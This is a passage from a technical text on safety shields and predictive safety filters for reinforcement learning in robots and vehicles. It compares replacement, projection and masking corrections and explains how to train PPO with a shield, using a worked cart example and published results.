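Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the general version as a condition on sets. Each set in the tube must contain every state that the planned action and any permitted disturbance can produce from any state in the previous set. All the sets must lie within the limits, and the last must also lie in the terminal set.

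Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid computing these sets. They plan a single path and tighten its limits instead. If a limit has the form Ax ≤ 1, the plan must satisfy Ax ≤ 1 − εᵢ at step i, where

ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε√ρⁱ

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could steer the machine back to its planned path. A disturbance shifts the machine off the old plan, but feedback would shrink this shift to at most ε√ρⁱ by step i of the new plan. The limits in the new plan are looser by the same amount, because each moment is one step closer than it was in the old plan. A cart that is already braking fully cannot correct a shift, so its position limit has to tighten by the full 5 centimetres per step.

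For the pendulum, ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 tighten the limits by 38 per cent at the end of the plan. The theorem states that for every ε the filter can tolerate a small enough model error, but it does not give the size of that error. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's values by random simulation, so the evidence for them is weaker than the theorem may suggest. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the error bound holds only with a stated probability.

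### Moving obstacles

For a moving obstacle, the shield needs a second tube containing every place the obstacle could be. Suppose the cart has a person ahead of it instead of a wall, and the person can walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. Coasting and then braking takes 2 seconds and ends at 9.75 metres. The person can cover 4 metres in that time, so the shield can accept coasting only if the person is now beyond 13.75 metres.

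A person can still walk into a machine that has stopped, so the shield can only aim for passive safety, which here means that the machine is at rest before any contact. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied passive safety to a simulated robot arm with six joints. Following an industrial standard, they assume that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s. The shield encloses the person's possible positions and the arm's planned movement in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). It accepts the movement only if the arm's capsules do not overlap the person's before the arm has stopped. With the braking limits they set, a joint turning at full speed takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, and a hand can travel about 45 centimetres in that time.

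In tests with recorded human movements, the arm without a shield hit the person in about 20 per cent of runs. With the shield, the arm never hit the person, although the person walked into the stationary arm in about 10 per cent of runs. Both versions reached their targets about 65 per cent of the time. The result depends on measuring the person's position reliably and on the arm following its planned path exactly.

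Standing still is a safe terminal state only if others will stop or if the designer accepts being hit. Neither condition held for the corridor robot, so its terminal set consisted of the side pocket and the goal. In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Hu (2026) distinguishes these two cases and shows how the time needed to reach the terminal set affects the shield. If an obstacle's acceleration is uncertain by 1 m/s², its position is uncertain by half a metre after 1 second but by 4.5 metres after 3. A backup controller that reaches safety sooner therefore makes the shield more permissive. Hu trains a backup controller to reach safety sooner and adjusts the acceleration bounds from observed motion.

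The obstacle may also be out of sight. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) has the robot predict where someone hidden behind a corner could be and keep a backup manoeuvre that avoids all those places. Its proof covers every movement within the prediction. On a real robot, the filter intervened before the sensors detected anyone.

### When the solver fails or is late

An optimiser can fail to find a plan even when one has been proven to exist. According to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), solvers can fail on nonconvex problems without warning, whereas gatekeeper only simulates candidates forward. To handle such failures, the controller stores the last valid plan and executes its next action whenever the solver returns nothing usable. A solver that runs out of time can also return any plan that meets the constraints, since safety does not require the best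 one. A quick simulation can confirm that the plan meets them.

Bastani's shield likewise treats a proposed action as unsafe if the simulation exceeds its time limit, and uses the backup controller instead.

The machine keeps moving while the shield checks an action, so the result applies to a state the machine has already left. Thumm and Althoff therefore check one interval ahead. While the arm executes one movement, the shield checks the next movement and the stop that would follow it. If the check fails, the arm follows the last stopping movement that passed.

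A stored plan no longer helps once the real machine has departed from the model by more than the allowed error. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. This problem always has a solution because it penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, and the solution steers the machine back to states where the original problem can be solved. The recovery can use up a safety margin, but it cannot keep a cart within its limits once the cart has too little room to stop.

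### Computing times and tests on real machines

Checks that only simulate are much faster than those that optimise:

| Machine | Check | Time per check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm near a person (simulated) | reachable regions until the arm stops | 0.5 ms | 4 ms |
| Robot in the corridor (simulated) | model predictive shielding | 1.3 ms | 100 ms |
| Robot in the corridor (simulated) | gatekeeper, one candidate at a time | 10.9 ms | 100 ms |
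| Car with eight state variables (simulated) | model predictive shielding | 2.6 ms | 50 ms |
| Wheeled loader (real) | predictive safety filter | 280 ms between commands | 250 ms |
| Four-legged robot (real) | sampled footsteps in a full physics simulation | about 330 ms per plan | runs in the background |

These times are averages, but a guarantee depends on the slowest check. Simulating the candidates in parallel cut Gatekeeper's check time in the corridor to 1.3 milliseconds.

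*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding hardware test of a predictive filter among these studies, on a 23.2-ton loader that steers by bending in the middle. One PPO policy controls the engine and brakes 100 times a second to follow speed commands. A second proposes speed and steering commands four times a second, and the filter checks them. Because the first policy makes the machine respond consistently, the filter can use a simple model for its predictions. The filter's terminal set includes only states with enough clearance for a full stop. With the published parameters, that clearance is about 5 metres at a steady 3 m/s, plus an allowance for the machine's swing as it steers.

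The designers set the safety margin for model error to the largest deviation in their recorded runs. Their proof follows the argument above and holds as long as the real error stays within this margin. The recordings provide only statistical evidence that it will. For the test, they deliberately placed the reference path close to the walls of a corridor. The filter steered the loader away and kept its side about half a metre from the walls.

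One command arrived after 0.59 seconds instead of 0.25. The loader was moving slowly to its end point, so the delay caused no incident. At 3 m/s it would have travelled an extra metre, and the stopping distance formula allows for only one 0.25-second period of delay. A separate timer that starts the stored plan when a command is late would handle such cases.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety check more time by filtering a robot's planned footsteps instead of its joint movements. The walking policy runs 50 times a second and continues with the old footsteps while the optimiser looks for better ones, so a late plan is out of date but does not make the robot fall. The method penalises collisions and has no proven terminal set, which is very hard to find for a walking robot. In simulation, it greatly reduced contact with obstacles but did not eliminate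 it.

A filter that is too slow for a real robot can still do well in simulation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that compares 200 candidate actions and takes more than four times its 50-millisecond limit. The delay did not affect the task results because the simulator paused until the filter finished, whereas a real arm would have kept moving.

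### Lookahead or a stored set

The advantage of lookahead grows with the number of state variables. Simulating one continuation takes time proportional to the number of steps, and each extra variable adds only a little work. A grid with 100 intervals per variable would need 10¹⁶ cells for the eight-variable car, yet model predictive shielding checked an action in under 3 milliseconds. The shield also needs hardly any memory, since it stores at most one plan. Optimisation takes more computing than simulation, but it can still take less than conventional planning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner with a predictive filter for a drifting car needed on average 3.6 times less computing than a planner based on optimisation alone.

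Changing surroundings favour lookahead even for small systems, because moving a wall changes only one constraint in the next search.

A stored set is better when the surroundings are fixed, the safety model has few variables and the on-board computer is slow. Looking up a cell or evaluating a few inequalities takes a short, predictable time and doesn't rely on a solver that could fail. A stored function can also be quick on a larger machine. For example, the filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), which evaluates a learned safety value, took about 3 milliseconds on a real car. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set, up to numerical error, whereas lookahead accepts only states from which its particular backup controller or optimiser finds a way to stay safe.

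The two approaches also work together, since every lookahead method with a hard guarantee needs a terminal set. If a machine can stop, standstill can usually serve as that set. If it cannot, as with an aircraft in flight, the designer can compute a small invariant set in advance and use lookahead to extend it.

Checking more often makes a shield more permissive, so Thumm and Althoff's shield in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) checks every 4 milliseconds, while the policy chooses a new target every 200 milliseconds. The robot arm can therefore start moving towards a target that a person is blocking and stop only if the person stays there.

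## Correcting an unsafe proposal

When a shield classifies a proposed action as unsafe, it must execute a different one. Any safe action preserves the guarantee, because the induction proof works for all of them, but the choice affects how the machine moves and what the learner experiences. Krasowski and colleagues divide the options into replacement, projection and masking.

### Three corrections applied to the cart

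Let a be the proposed action, ã the executed action, A the set of actions the motor accepts, and Aₛ the set of actions that are safe in the current state.

Replacement keeps safe proposals and exchanges unsafe ones for an action ψ that depends only on the state:

ã = a if a is in Aₛ, otherwise ã = ψ(s)

The usual choices for ψ(s) are the backup controller's action and a random draw from the safe set. Projection instead picks the safe action nearest to the proposal:

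ã = the u in Aₛ that minimises ‖u − a‖

Masking lets the policy choose only from the safe set. The simplest version for continuous actions, linear masking, squeezes the motor's whole range into the safe range:

ã = min Aₛ + (a − min A) × (max Aₛ − min Aₛ)/(max A − min A)

At p = 6 and v = 3, the cart's safe actions run from −2 to 0.28 m/s², so linear masking gives ã = −2 + 0.57(a + 2).

| Proposed | Backup replacement | Random replacement | Projection | Linear masking |
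|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | any value from −2 to 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.86 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Masking is the only method that changes a proposal to coast, even though coasting is safe here. Under masking, the learner has to propose 1.51 to make the cart coast, and this value changes with the state. Every safe acceleration remains available under all the methods, so the best shielded policy performs equally well with each. The methods differ in how easily a learner finds that policy and in how the cart behaves until then.

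Random replacement does not require a description of the safe set, because the shield can draw from the motor's full range until a draw passes the check. Since 57 per cent of the cart's range is safe here, this takes 1.75 draws on average. In a state where only full braking is safe, the shield would almost never draw exactly −2, so it also needs a backup controller.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that neither kind of replacement considers which safe action would serve the task best. When a learner ranks several actions, Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield execute the second choice. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and others that approximates projection without an optimiser by sampling new actions near the proposal and executing the closest safe one. If none is safe, the backup controller acts.

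### The distribution of executed actions

Suppose the policy draws its proposals at this state from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About 29 per cent of them exceed 0.28 and are unsafe.

| Method | Effect on the proposals | Average executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Backup replacement | the unsafe 29 per cent all become −2 | −0.75 |
| Random replacement | the unsafe 29 per cent spread evenly from −2 to 0.28 | −0.42 |
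| Projection | the unsafe 29 per cent all become 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Linear masking | the whole curve moves to −0.86 and narrows to a spread of 0.285 | −0.86 |

Backup replacement and projection map the unsafe proposals to a single action, so the learner tries that action far more often than its neighbours. This causes action aliasing, which is discussed in the next section. Random replacement explores the safe set evenly, but it keeps adding randomness even when the learner would do better to use what it has already learned. Linear masking preserves the shape of the learner's action distribution, and so the way it explores.

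### When projection is a quadratic program

For the cart, projection only has to compare the proposal with 0.28 and take the smaller value. With several actions it becomes an optimisation problem, which is easiest when the safety constraints are linear in the action:

minimise ‖u − a‖² subject to Cu ≤ d

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. For example, if a drone's two thrusts may total at most 1 and the policy proposes 1 and 0.6, projection subtracts 0.3 from each, and the drone executes 0.7 and 0.3.

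The machine's motion may still be nonlinear in the state. Krasowski and colleagues consider control-affine systems, whose equations have the form

ẋ = m(x) + b(x)a

The barrier condition from the section on safe sets then becomes

∇h(x) · [m(x) + b(x)a] ≥ −α(h(x))

The state is known when the shield checks a proposal, so everything in the condition except a is a fixed number, and the condition is linear in a. For the cart with α(h) = 2h, the condition is −3(1 + a/2) ≥ −3.5, which gives the limit of 0.33 that proved too high for a shield acting only every half second. The exact condition for half-second steps, a² + 14a − 4 ≤ 0, has a squared term, so it does not give a quadratic program. Replacing the curved safe set with the polytope makes the constraints linear again but lowers the limit from 0.28 to 0.25.

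Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that projection is a convex program if the constraints are curved but the safe action set is convex. Solving it takes more computation, but it still has a single solution, which is why Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity. Without convexity, there may be more than one nearest safe action. For example, a car heading straight for a post might be able to avoid it by steering left or right, so a proposal to go straight would have two equally close corrections. Krasowski and colleagues cite a method for nonlinear systems that solves a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices and can take much longer. Its developers nevertheless ran it on a small physical racing car.

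Finding the constraints can take more work than solving the optimisation problem. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that correcting an unsafe action takes little computation when the safe action set is given, but may be intractable when the shield has to derive that set from a set of safe states. Markgraf and colleagues say it is much harder to check a whole region of possible next states against the invariant safe set than to check whether one action lies in a known set.

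### Trouble at the boundary

Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, where small numerical errors matter. The cart's limit is about 0.2801. If the solver returns 0.281, the cart's resting point lies 0.8 millimetres past the 10-metre line. At the next step even full braking violates the constraint, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Krasowski and colleagues ran into such infeasible problems in practice and recommend keeping an earlier solution or a backup controller ready.

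Projecting to the edge of the safe set also leaves little choice for the next step. After the projected action of 0.28, only full braking is safe, whereas after the backup action of −2, the next safe range runs from −2 to 1.08. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly shrink the safe action set under projection. They suggest projecting to a point inside the set, at a distance from the edge that the learner could adjust.

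Kasaura and colleagues tested two alternatives that use a central point c of the safe set. Alpha-projection moves an unsafe proposal straight towards c until it reaches the safe set. For linear constraints, a formula gives the result without an optimiser. Radial squashing also changes safe proposals:

ã = c + tanh(‖a − c‖/‖b − c‖)(b − c)

Here b is the point where the ray from c through a leaves the safe set. For the cart, c is −0.86, and b is 0.28 for any proposal above c. A proposal of +2 becomes 0.265, just inside the edge, and a proposal of 0 becomes −0.13. On simulated robots, both methods performed about as well as established projection methods and took less computing time. In more than one dimension, they also reduce aliasing, since proposals in different directions from c lead to different actions.

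### Why masking is harder with continuous actions

With a short list of actions, the shield can check each one, set the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and rescale the rest:

πₛ(a | s) = π(a | s)/(sum of π over the safe actions) for safe a, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the cart can choose among accelerations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Only the first three are safe, and their probabilities add up to 0.6. Masking sets the other two probabilities to zero and divides the safe ones by 0.6, giving 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. A deep Q-network takes its maximum over the safe actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that masked versions of PPO and deep Q-learning already exist and accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input.

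Actions in a continuous range can't be listed and checked one by one, so masking requires the shield to have a description of the whole safe set, or at least a large part of it. A check that can approve only one action at a time is enough for replacing an unsafe action but not for masking. The policy must also be able to produce actions inside a set whose shape changes from state to state.

Krasowski and colleagues introduced linear masking as the first form of masking for continuous actions. They require the safe set to be a box (an independent range for each action) with the same centre as the full range. The cart's safe range has a different centre, but the formula still keeps the cart safe because it maps the ends of the full range to the ends of the safe range.

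The box restricts the learner more when actions interact. A planar drone climbs according to the sum of its two thrusts and rotates according to their difference. Suppose each thrust runs from −1 to 1 in scaled units, and the two may differ by at most 0.2. The safe set is then a diagonal strip. The largest box that fits inside it covers only about 5 per cent of its area, so the learner could not use the other 95 per cent of the safe actions.

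### Masks for general convex sets

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to polytopes, zonotopes and other convex sets. At each step, a convex optimisation program scales a zonotope to make it as large as possible while every action in it keeps the system inside the invariant safe set. The paper then gives three ways to confine the policy to the resulting set.

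The ray mask shrinks each proposal towards the centre c of the safe set:

ã = c + (λₛ/λ)(a − c)

Here λₛ is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of the proposal, and λ is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the full range. Each proposal leads to a different action. At the cart's example state, the mask leaves proposals below −0.86 unchanged and compresses those above it, so coasting becomes −0.52. The method works for any convex set with a computable centre and boundary, but finding the edge of a zonotope requires solving a small optimisation problem.

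The generator mask uses the structure of a zonotope directly. The policy outputs numbers β between −1 and 1, one for each direction of the zonotope, and the shield executes

ã = c + Gβ

For the cart, c is −0.86 and G is 1.14, so β = 1 gives 0.28 and β = −1 gives full braking. The correction needs only a matrix multiplication, but the number of directions must be the same in every state because the policy network has a fixed number of outputs. A Gaussian policy can also produce values outside the range from −1 to 1, so the program must clip them to keep the guarantee.

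The distributional mask is the closest counterpart to masking a list of actions. It cuts off the policy's distribution at the edge of the safe set and scales up what remains. For the Gaussian in the earlier example, it removes the unsafe 29 per cent and multiplies the rest of the density by 1.4, which gives an average acceleration of −0.24. When an action has several components, no simple formula describes the result, so the method draws each action by a random walk inside the safe set. The walk takes N³ steps for N components, or 216 steps for a robot with six motors.

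Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement and ordinary PPO on four simulated tasks, training ten times with each method. In the first three tasks, the mask allows only safe actions. In the fourth, it limits the combined power of a walking robot's motors. The table gives average scores after training, and higher is better.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | Ordinary PPO | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
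|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Planar drone | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to test |

Masking clearly beat random replacement for the point robot and the walking robot, but the two methods differed little for the two drones. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage when the allowed set is not too small. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, although its allowed set is the same in every state.

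Part of the point robot's result may come from how the researchers tested it. With random replacement, the robot often reached its goal during training. For the tests, they switched off the policy's randomness, and the robot failed in all ten illustrated runs.

Computing the safe set accounted for most of the extra training time. On the planar drone, ordinary PPO took 1.0 hours, the generator mask 2.5, random replacement 2.8, the ray mask 3.1 and the distributional mask 4.1. Random replacement took about as long as masking because this version draws from the same computed set. For the walking robot, the distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for ordinary PPO.

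The distributional mask may have underperformed because Stolz and colleagues treated the scaling factor as constant when updating the policy, although it changes with the policy's mean. A follow-up, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), reports that such approximations severely degrade performance, and that more accurate estimates significantly improved it on three benchmarks.

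All three masks require a convex set, so in the example of the car and the post, the designer would have to choose one side of the post and give up the other.

### A comparison of all three corrections

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a planar drone at a fixed point despite disturbances. They used five learners: TD3, SAC, a deep Q-network, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They used linear masking for continuous actions, while the mask for the deep Q-network and discrete PPO removed unsafe actions from the list of choices. They trained each combination ten times with different random seeds. All the shields for a task used the same invariant safe set, so differences in the results came from the correction, not the safety check.

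No shielded learner violated the safety requirement, in training or afterwards. Unshielded learners violated it during training, and on the drone task some never learned to stay safe. Averaged over the five learners, random replacement earned the most reward on the drone task. On the pendulum, the methods differed little.

The results for individual learners are less uniform. The table gives average scores on the drone task after training without a penalty for unsafe proposals. Scores closer to zero are better.

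| Learner | Random replacement | Backup replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

With SAC, random replacement scored −0.15, ahead of projection at −0.20 and backup replacement at −0.21. With continuous PPO, random replacement came third, and the gap between backup replacement and projection was small compared with the run-to-run variation of about 0.1. TD3 did best with masking, which was the worst method for continuous PPO.

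With SAC, the shield changed 52 per cent of proposals under projection but only 5 per cent under random replacement. This fits the observation that projection keeps the system near the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe.

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement was the easiest method to implement for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They also call for tests on more complex tasks before anyone draws firmer conclusions.

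### How far the ranking carries

Both tasks reward the system for staying near the middle of its safe set. A backup controller steers towards the middle, so replacing an unsafe action with a backup action also helps with the task. A random safe action does little harm, because the system stays close to the middle.

The cart's reward is the distance it travels, which encourages it to move towards the wall. Suppose an untrained policy always proposes full acceleration from p = 6 and v = 3. Under projection, the cart accelerates at 0.28 for one step, then brakes steadily and stops at the 10-metre line. Under backup replacement, it brakes for two steps, accelerates for one, brakes for two more and stops at 9.75 metres. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 3.96 under projection and 3.70 under backup replacement. Linear masking gives the same motion as projection because it maps the highest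 proposal to the highest safe action. A trained policy could avoid the jerky motion of backup replacement by proposing safe actions, but it would first have to learn where the safety limit lies.

Markgraf and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks. In their navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action often lies on the edge of the safe set, which is where projection moves unsafe actions. Projection performed well in this task even without a penalty when they used a learner with a random policy, but they did not test replacement or masking.

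The result for masking generalizes least, because the comparison included only the linear version for continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues had also defined the drone's two actions as total thrust and a separate tilt command, which suits a box. When Stolz and colleagues used the two thrusts as actions instead, the program often could not find a suitable box. Their more general masks matched random replacement on the drones and clearly beat it on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues did not test backup replacement or projection, so no single experiment compares the newer masks with all the older methods.

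In practice, the choice of correction method often depends on the information available to the shield. A shield that simulates one continuation, such as model predictive shielding, can only approve or reject an action, so backup replacement is the natural choice. With a barrier function and linear constraints, projection takes almost no computation. Masking is worth trying when the shield can compute a convex safe set at every step, and the generator mask then adds very little computation.

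## Training PPO with the shield in the loop

Training PPO with the shield in place exposes the policy to the shield's corrections and prevents accidents early in training. If an engineer adds the shield only afterwards, the policy encounters corrections that were absent from its training. Training with the shield also complicates the data, because the reward sometimes results from the shield's corrected action rather than the action PPO proposed.

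### The procedure

For the cart, training runs as follows.

1. Draw a starting state from which the shield can keep the cart safe.
2. At each step, let the policy propose an acceleration a, and record its probability density.
3. Send the proposal through the shield, which returns the executed action ã.
4. Store the state, a, the recorded density, the next state and the reward. The reward is what ã earned, minus a penalty w(a − ã)² for the correction.
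5. Log separately whether the shield intervened, how large the correction was, and what the reward was before the penalty.
6. When the batch is full, update the policy and the critic as in ordinary PPO and discard the batch.

The first step is needed because a crash is inevitable from some states outside the failure set. If the program draws positions uniformly between 0 and 10 metres and speeds between 0 and 6 m/s, 30 per cent of the states are like this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use safe resets, in which the program draws a random state, checks whether the shield can certify an action there, and draws again if it can't. This works even for a predictive filter, which has no stored safe set to draw from. In their tests on a simulated drone, safe resets significantly improved convergence.

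The penalised reward can rise because the policy is doing the task better or because the shield is correcting it less, so the separate log is useful. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a lower intervention rate often goes with a higher reward, but there are exceptions, some of which appear below.

### Which action to store

PPO should store the proposed action. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log density of the action the policy drew, which is the proposal. The shield's correction depends on the state and the proposal but not on the parameters θ, so it drops out of the derivation, just as the cart's equations of motion do.

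Storing the executed action with its density under the policy gives misleading ratios. Suppose that at p = 6 and v = 3 the policy is a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Projection changes about 99 per cent of its proposals to 0.28, but the Gaussian's density at 0.28 is only 0.04 because the policy rarely proposes values near it. If an update moves the mean from 1.5 to 1.45, this density rises by 27 per cent and the ratio exceeds the usual clipping limit of 1.2, even though the chance of executing 0.28 falls from 99.3 to 99.0 per cent.

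Storing executed actions also stops the baseline from working properly. A constant error in the critic averages out when the stored actions are the policy's own proposals, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's draws. With executed actions, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is the same for almost every sample, (0.28 − 1.5)/0.25 = −4.88. A small error in the critic's value for this state therefore shifts the mean consistently, down if the value is too low and up if it is too high.

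Off-policy learners such as SAC and TD3 can train on either the proposed action or the shield's action ã. Their critic can estimate Q(s, a) from actions chosen by any policy, and the recorded reward and next state resulted from ã. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest viewing the shield as an expert whose actions the learner can learn from. But training only on ã leaves the critic with no data on unsafe proposals, so its values for them are guesses, and the policy may settle on a proposal whose guessed value is too high.

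Krasowski and colleagues compared four kinds of stored data: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for interventions, the executed action, and both. Storing both creates two records for each unsafe proposal, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action. The table gives the average score after training for PPO with continuous actions on their planar drone task, followed by the share of steps on which the shield intervened.

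| Stored data | PPO, random replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, random replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.39 / 23% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% |
| Proposed, with penalty | −0.28 / 10% | −0.33 / 44% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.22 / 26% |
| Executed | −0.43 / 86% | −0.44 / 68% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.21 / 28% |
| Both | −0.36 / 41% | −0.39 / 57% | −0.21 / 6% | −0.21 / 28% |

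PPO did worst with the executed action under both corrections. The drop was larger with discrete actions and random replacement, where the score fell from −0.13 to −0.42. The choice made little difference for TD3, where the differences were about as large as the variation between test episodes. SAC's scores also barely changed.

The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average across all five learners. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend it wherever possible, and recommend using executed actions only for off-policy learners. However, the penalty made no real difference for PPO with projection, possibly because it was a constant.

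### Action aliasing

At p = 6 and v = 3, the shield executes 0.28 whether the same policy proposes 0.5 or 2.5. Both proposals therefore lead to the same next state and reward, and their returns differ only through chance in later steps. This is called action aliasing. The shield maps many different unsafe proposals to one executed action, so the learner cannot distinguish them by their outcomes.

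Aliasing does no harm if 0.28 m/s² is the best action, as it is when the cart earns reward for distance. But if the cart has to stop at 9 metres to pick up a load, it should brake at 0.92 m/s² or more at this state, and 99 per cent of the samples give no information about the benefit of braking. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the mean equals the average slope of the return with respect to the proposal, and that slope is zero above 0.28 m/s². If the return rises by 1 for every extra 1 m/s² of braking, the gradient has a size of 0.007 instead of 1.

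Aliasing shrinks the signal more than the noise. If the advantage estimates have random errors of about 0.1, PPO needs roughly 900 visits to this state before the signal in their average is as large as the noise. Without aliasing, two or three visits would be enough.

When an action has several dimensions, projection loses only part of the information. In the earlier example of a drone whose two thrusts may total at most 1, the proposals (1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5) both become (0.7, 0.3). Projection preserves the difference between the thrusts, so the learner can still find out which difference works best, but it learns nothing about the total. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for convex safe sets, projection loses information in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and in more than one direction at a corner, where several constraints meet.

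Aliasing can stop training. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents through a filter based on a barrier function and an approximate model fitted to data. In 4 of 10 runs, the critic's estimates stopped varying with the action and learning stalled. Training the critic on executed actions did not fix this, but penalizing the filter's corrections did.

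### Restoring the gradient with a penalty

The penalty w(a − ã)² makes the unsafe proposals distinguishable again. With w = 1, the penalty is 1.22² = 1.49 for a proposal of 1.5 and 2.96 for a proposal of 2. The average penalty changes by 2.44w for each unit that the mean moves, so even a small w produces a slope larger than the 0.007 that remained under aliasing. The slope shrinks once the policy is inside the safe range. At a mean of −0.72, two standard deviations below the limit, it is under 0.01w.

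A constant penalty for each intervention gives PPO a much weaker signal, because proposals of 0.5 and 2.5 receive the same penalty. PPO can learn which way the limit lies only from the rare proposals that are already safe. For this policy, a constant penalty of 1 produces a slope of only 0.04, about a sixtieth of the slope from the squared penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried different forms and got their best results with the squared correction. A penalty on corrections also has an advantage over one on crashes, because it applies before anything has gone wrong and measures how far off the proposal was.

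Too large a weight makes PPO solve a different task. Suppose each extra 1 m/s² of executed acceleration adds 0.5 to the return, and the policy keeps its standard deviation of 0.5. Setting the gradient of return minus penalty to zero gives the mean that PPO should converge to:

| Weight w | Best mean | Share of proposals corrected | Average executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 81% | 0.23 |
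| 1 | 0.17 | 41% | 0.02 |
| 10 | −0.37 | 10% | −0.39 |

Without a penalty, the best policy proposes actions far above the limit and gets 0.28 every time. With a penalty weight of w = 10, the cart brakes where it could safely accelerate, because the policy samples its actions randomly and half its proposals would exceed the limit and be penalized even if its mean were exactly at the limit. PPO can recover some performance by narrowing the Gaussian, but then it explores less.

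Markgraf and colleagues saw this in their navigation task, where the best safe actions often lie at the edge of the safe set. A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method that resembles PPO without the ratio and the clip, scored −19 with the shield and no penalty. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, it scored −22, −41, −50 and −56. Interventions also rose, from 57 to 100 per episode at the two largest weights.

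Fewer interventions can also coincide with worse results. When TD3 controlled a building's battery and heat pump, a weight of 1 cut interventions from 17 per episode to none, while the score fell from −16 to −23.

The weight also depends on units. If the cart's program expressed accelerations in centimetres instead of metres, the same w would penalise corrections 10,000 times as heavily. It is sensible to scale all actions to the range −1 to 1, then try weights a factor of ten apart and compare the logged task reward, measured with the shield on and excluding the penalty.

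### Shield in the environment or in the policy

So far the shield has been part of the environment and has affected PPO only through the training data. It can instead be the last layer of the policy network. The policy then outputs safe actions, the critic evaluates only safe actions, and the training program differentiates through the projection. To do this, the program computes the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action by applying the implicit function theorem to the optimality conditions of the projection problem.

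Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value function. For any safe policy, there is a policy whose proposed actions are projected onto the safe policy's actions, so neither arrangement rules out a policy that the other allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* addresses whether filtering reduces return, which belongs in the section on performance.

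For some learners, including A2C, even the training is identical wherever the shield is placed. The proof covers a stochastic policy with a critic that estimates V(s) and advantages computed with GAE. These advantages depend only on rewards and the values of visited states, which are the same in both versions. The update also uses the gradient of the log density. The executed action has no ordinary density because projection concentrates probability at the boundary, but Gros, Zanon and Bemporad had already shown that the density of the proposed action gives an unbiased gradient. Both versions therefore compute the same update from the same data, and their parameters stay identical if they start identical.

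The proof doesn't cover PPO, because its modifications would have required long additional derivations, but much of the argument still applies. PPO has a random policy, a state-value critic and GAE, and its first update on each batch, when every ratio is 1, is an ordinary policy gradient step. Later passes use ratios of proposal densities, which also don't depend on where the shield is placed. The two versions of PPO should therefore also be equivalent, as long as both store proposals.

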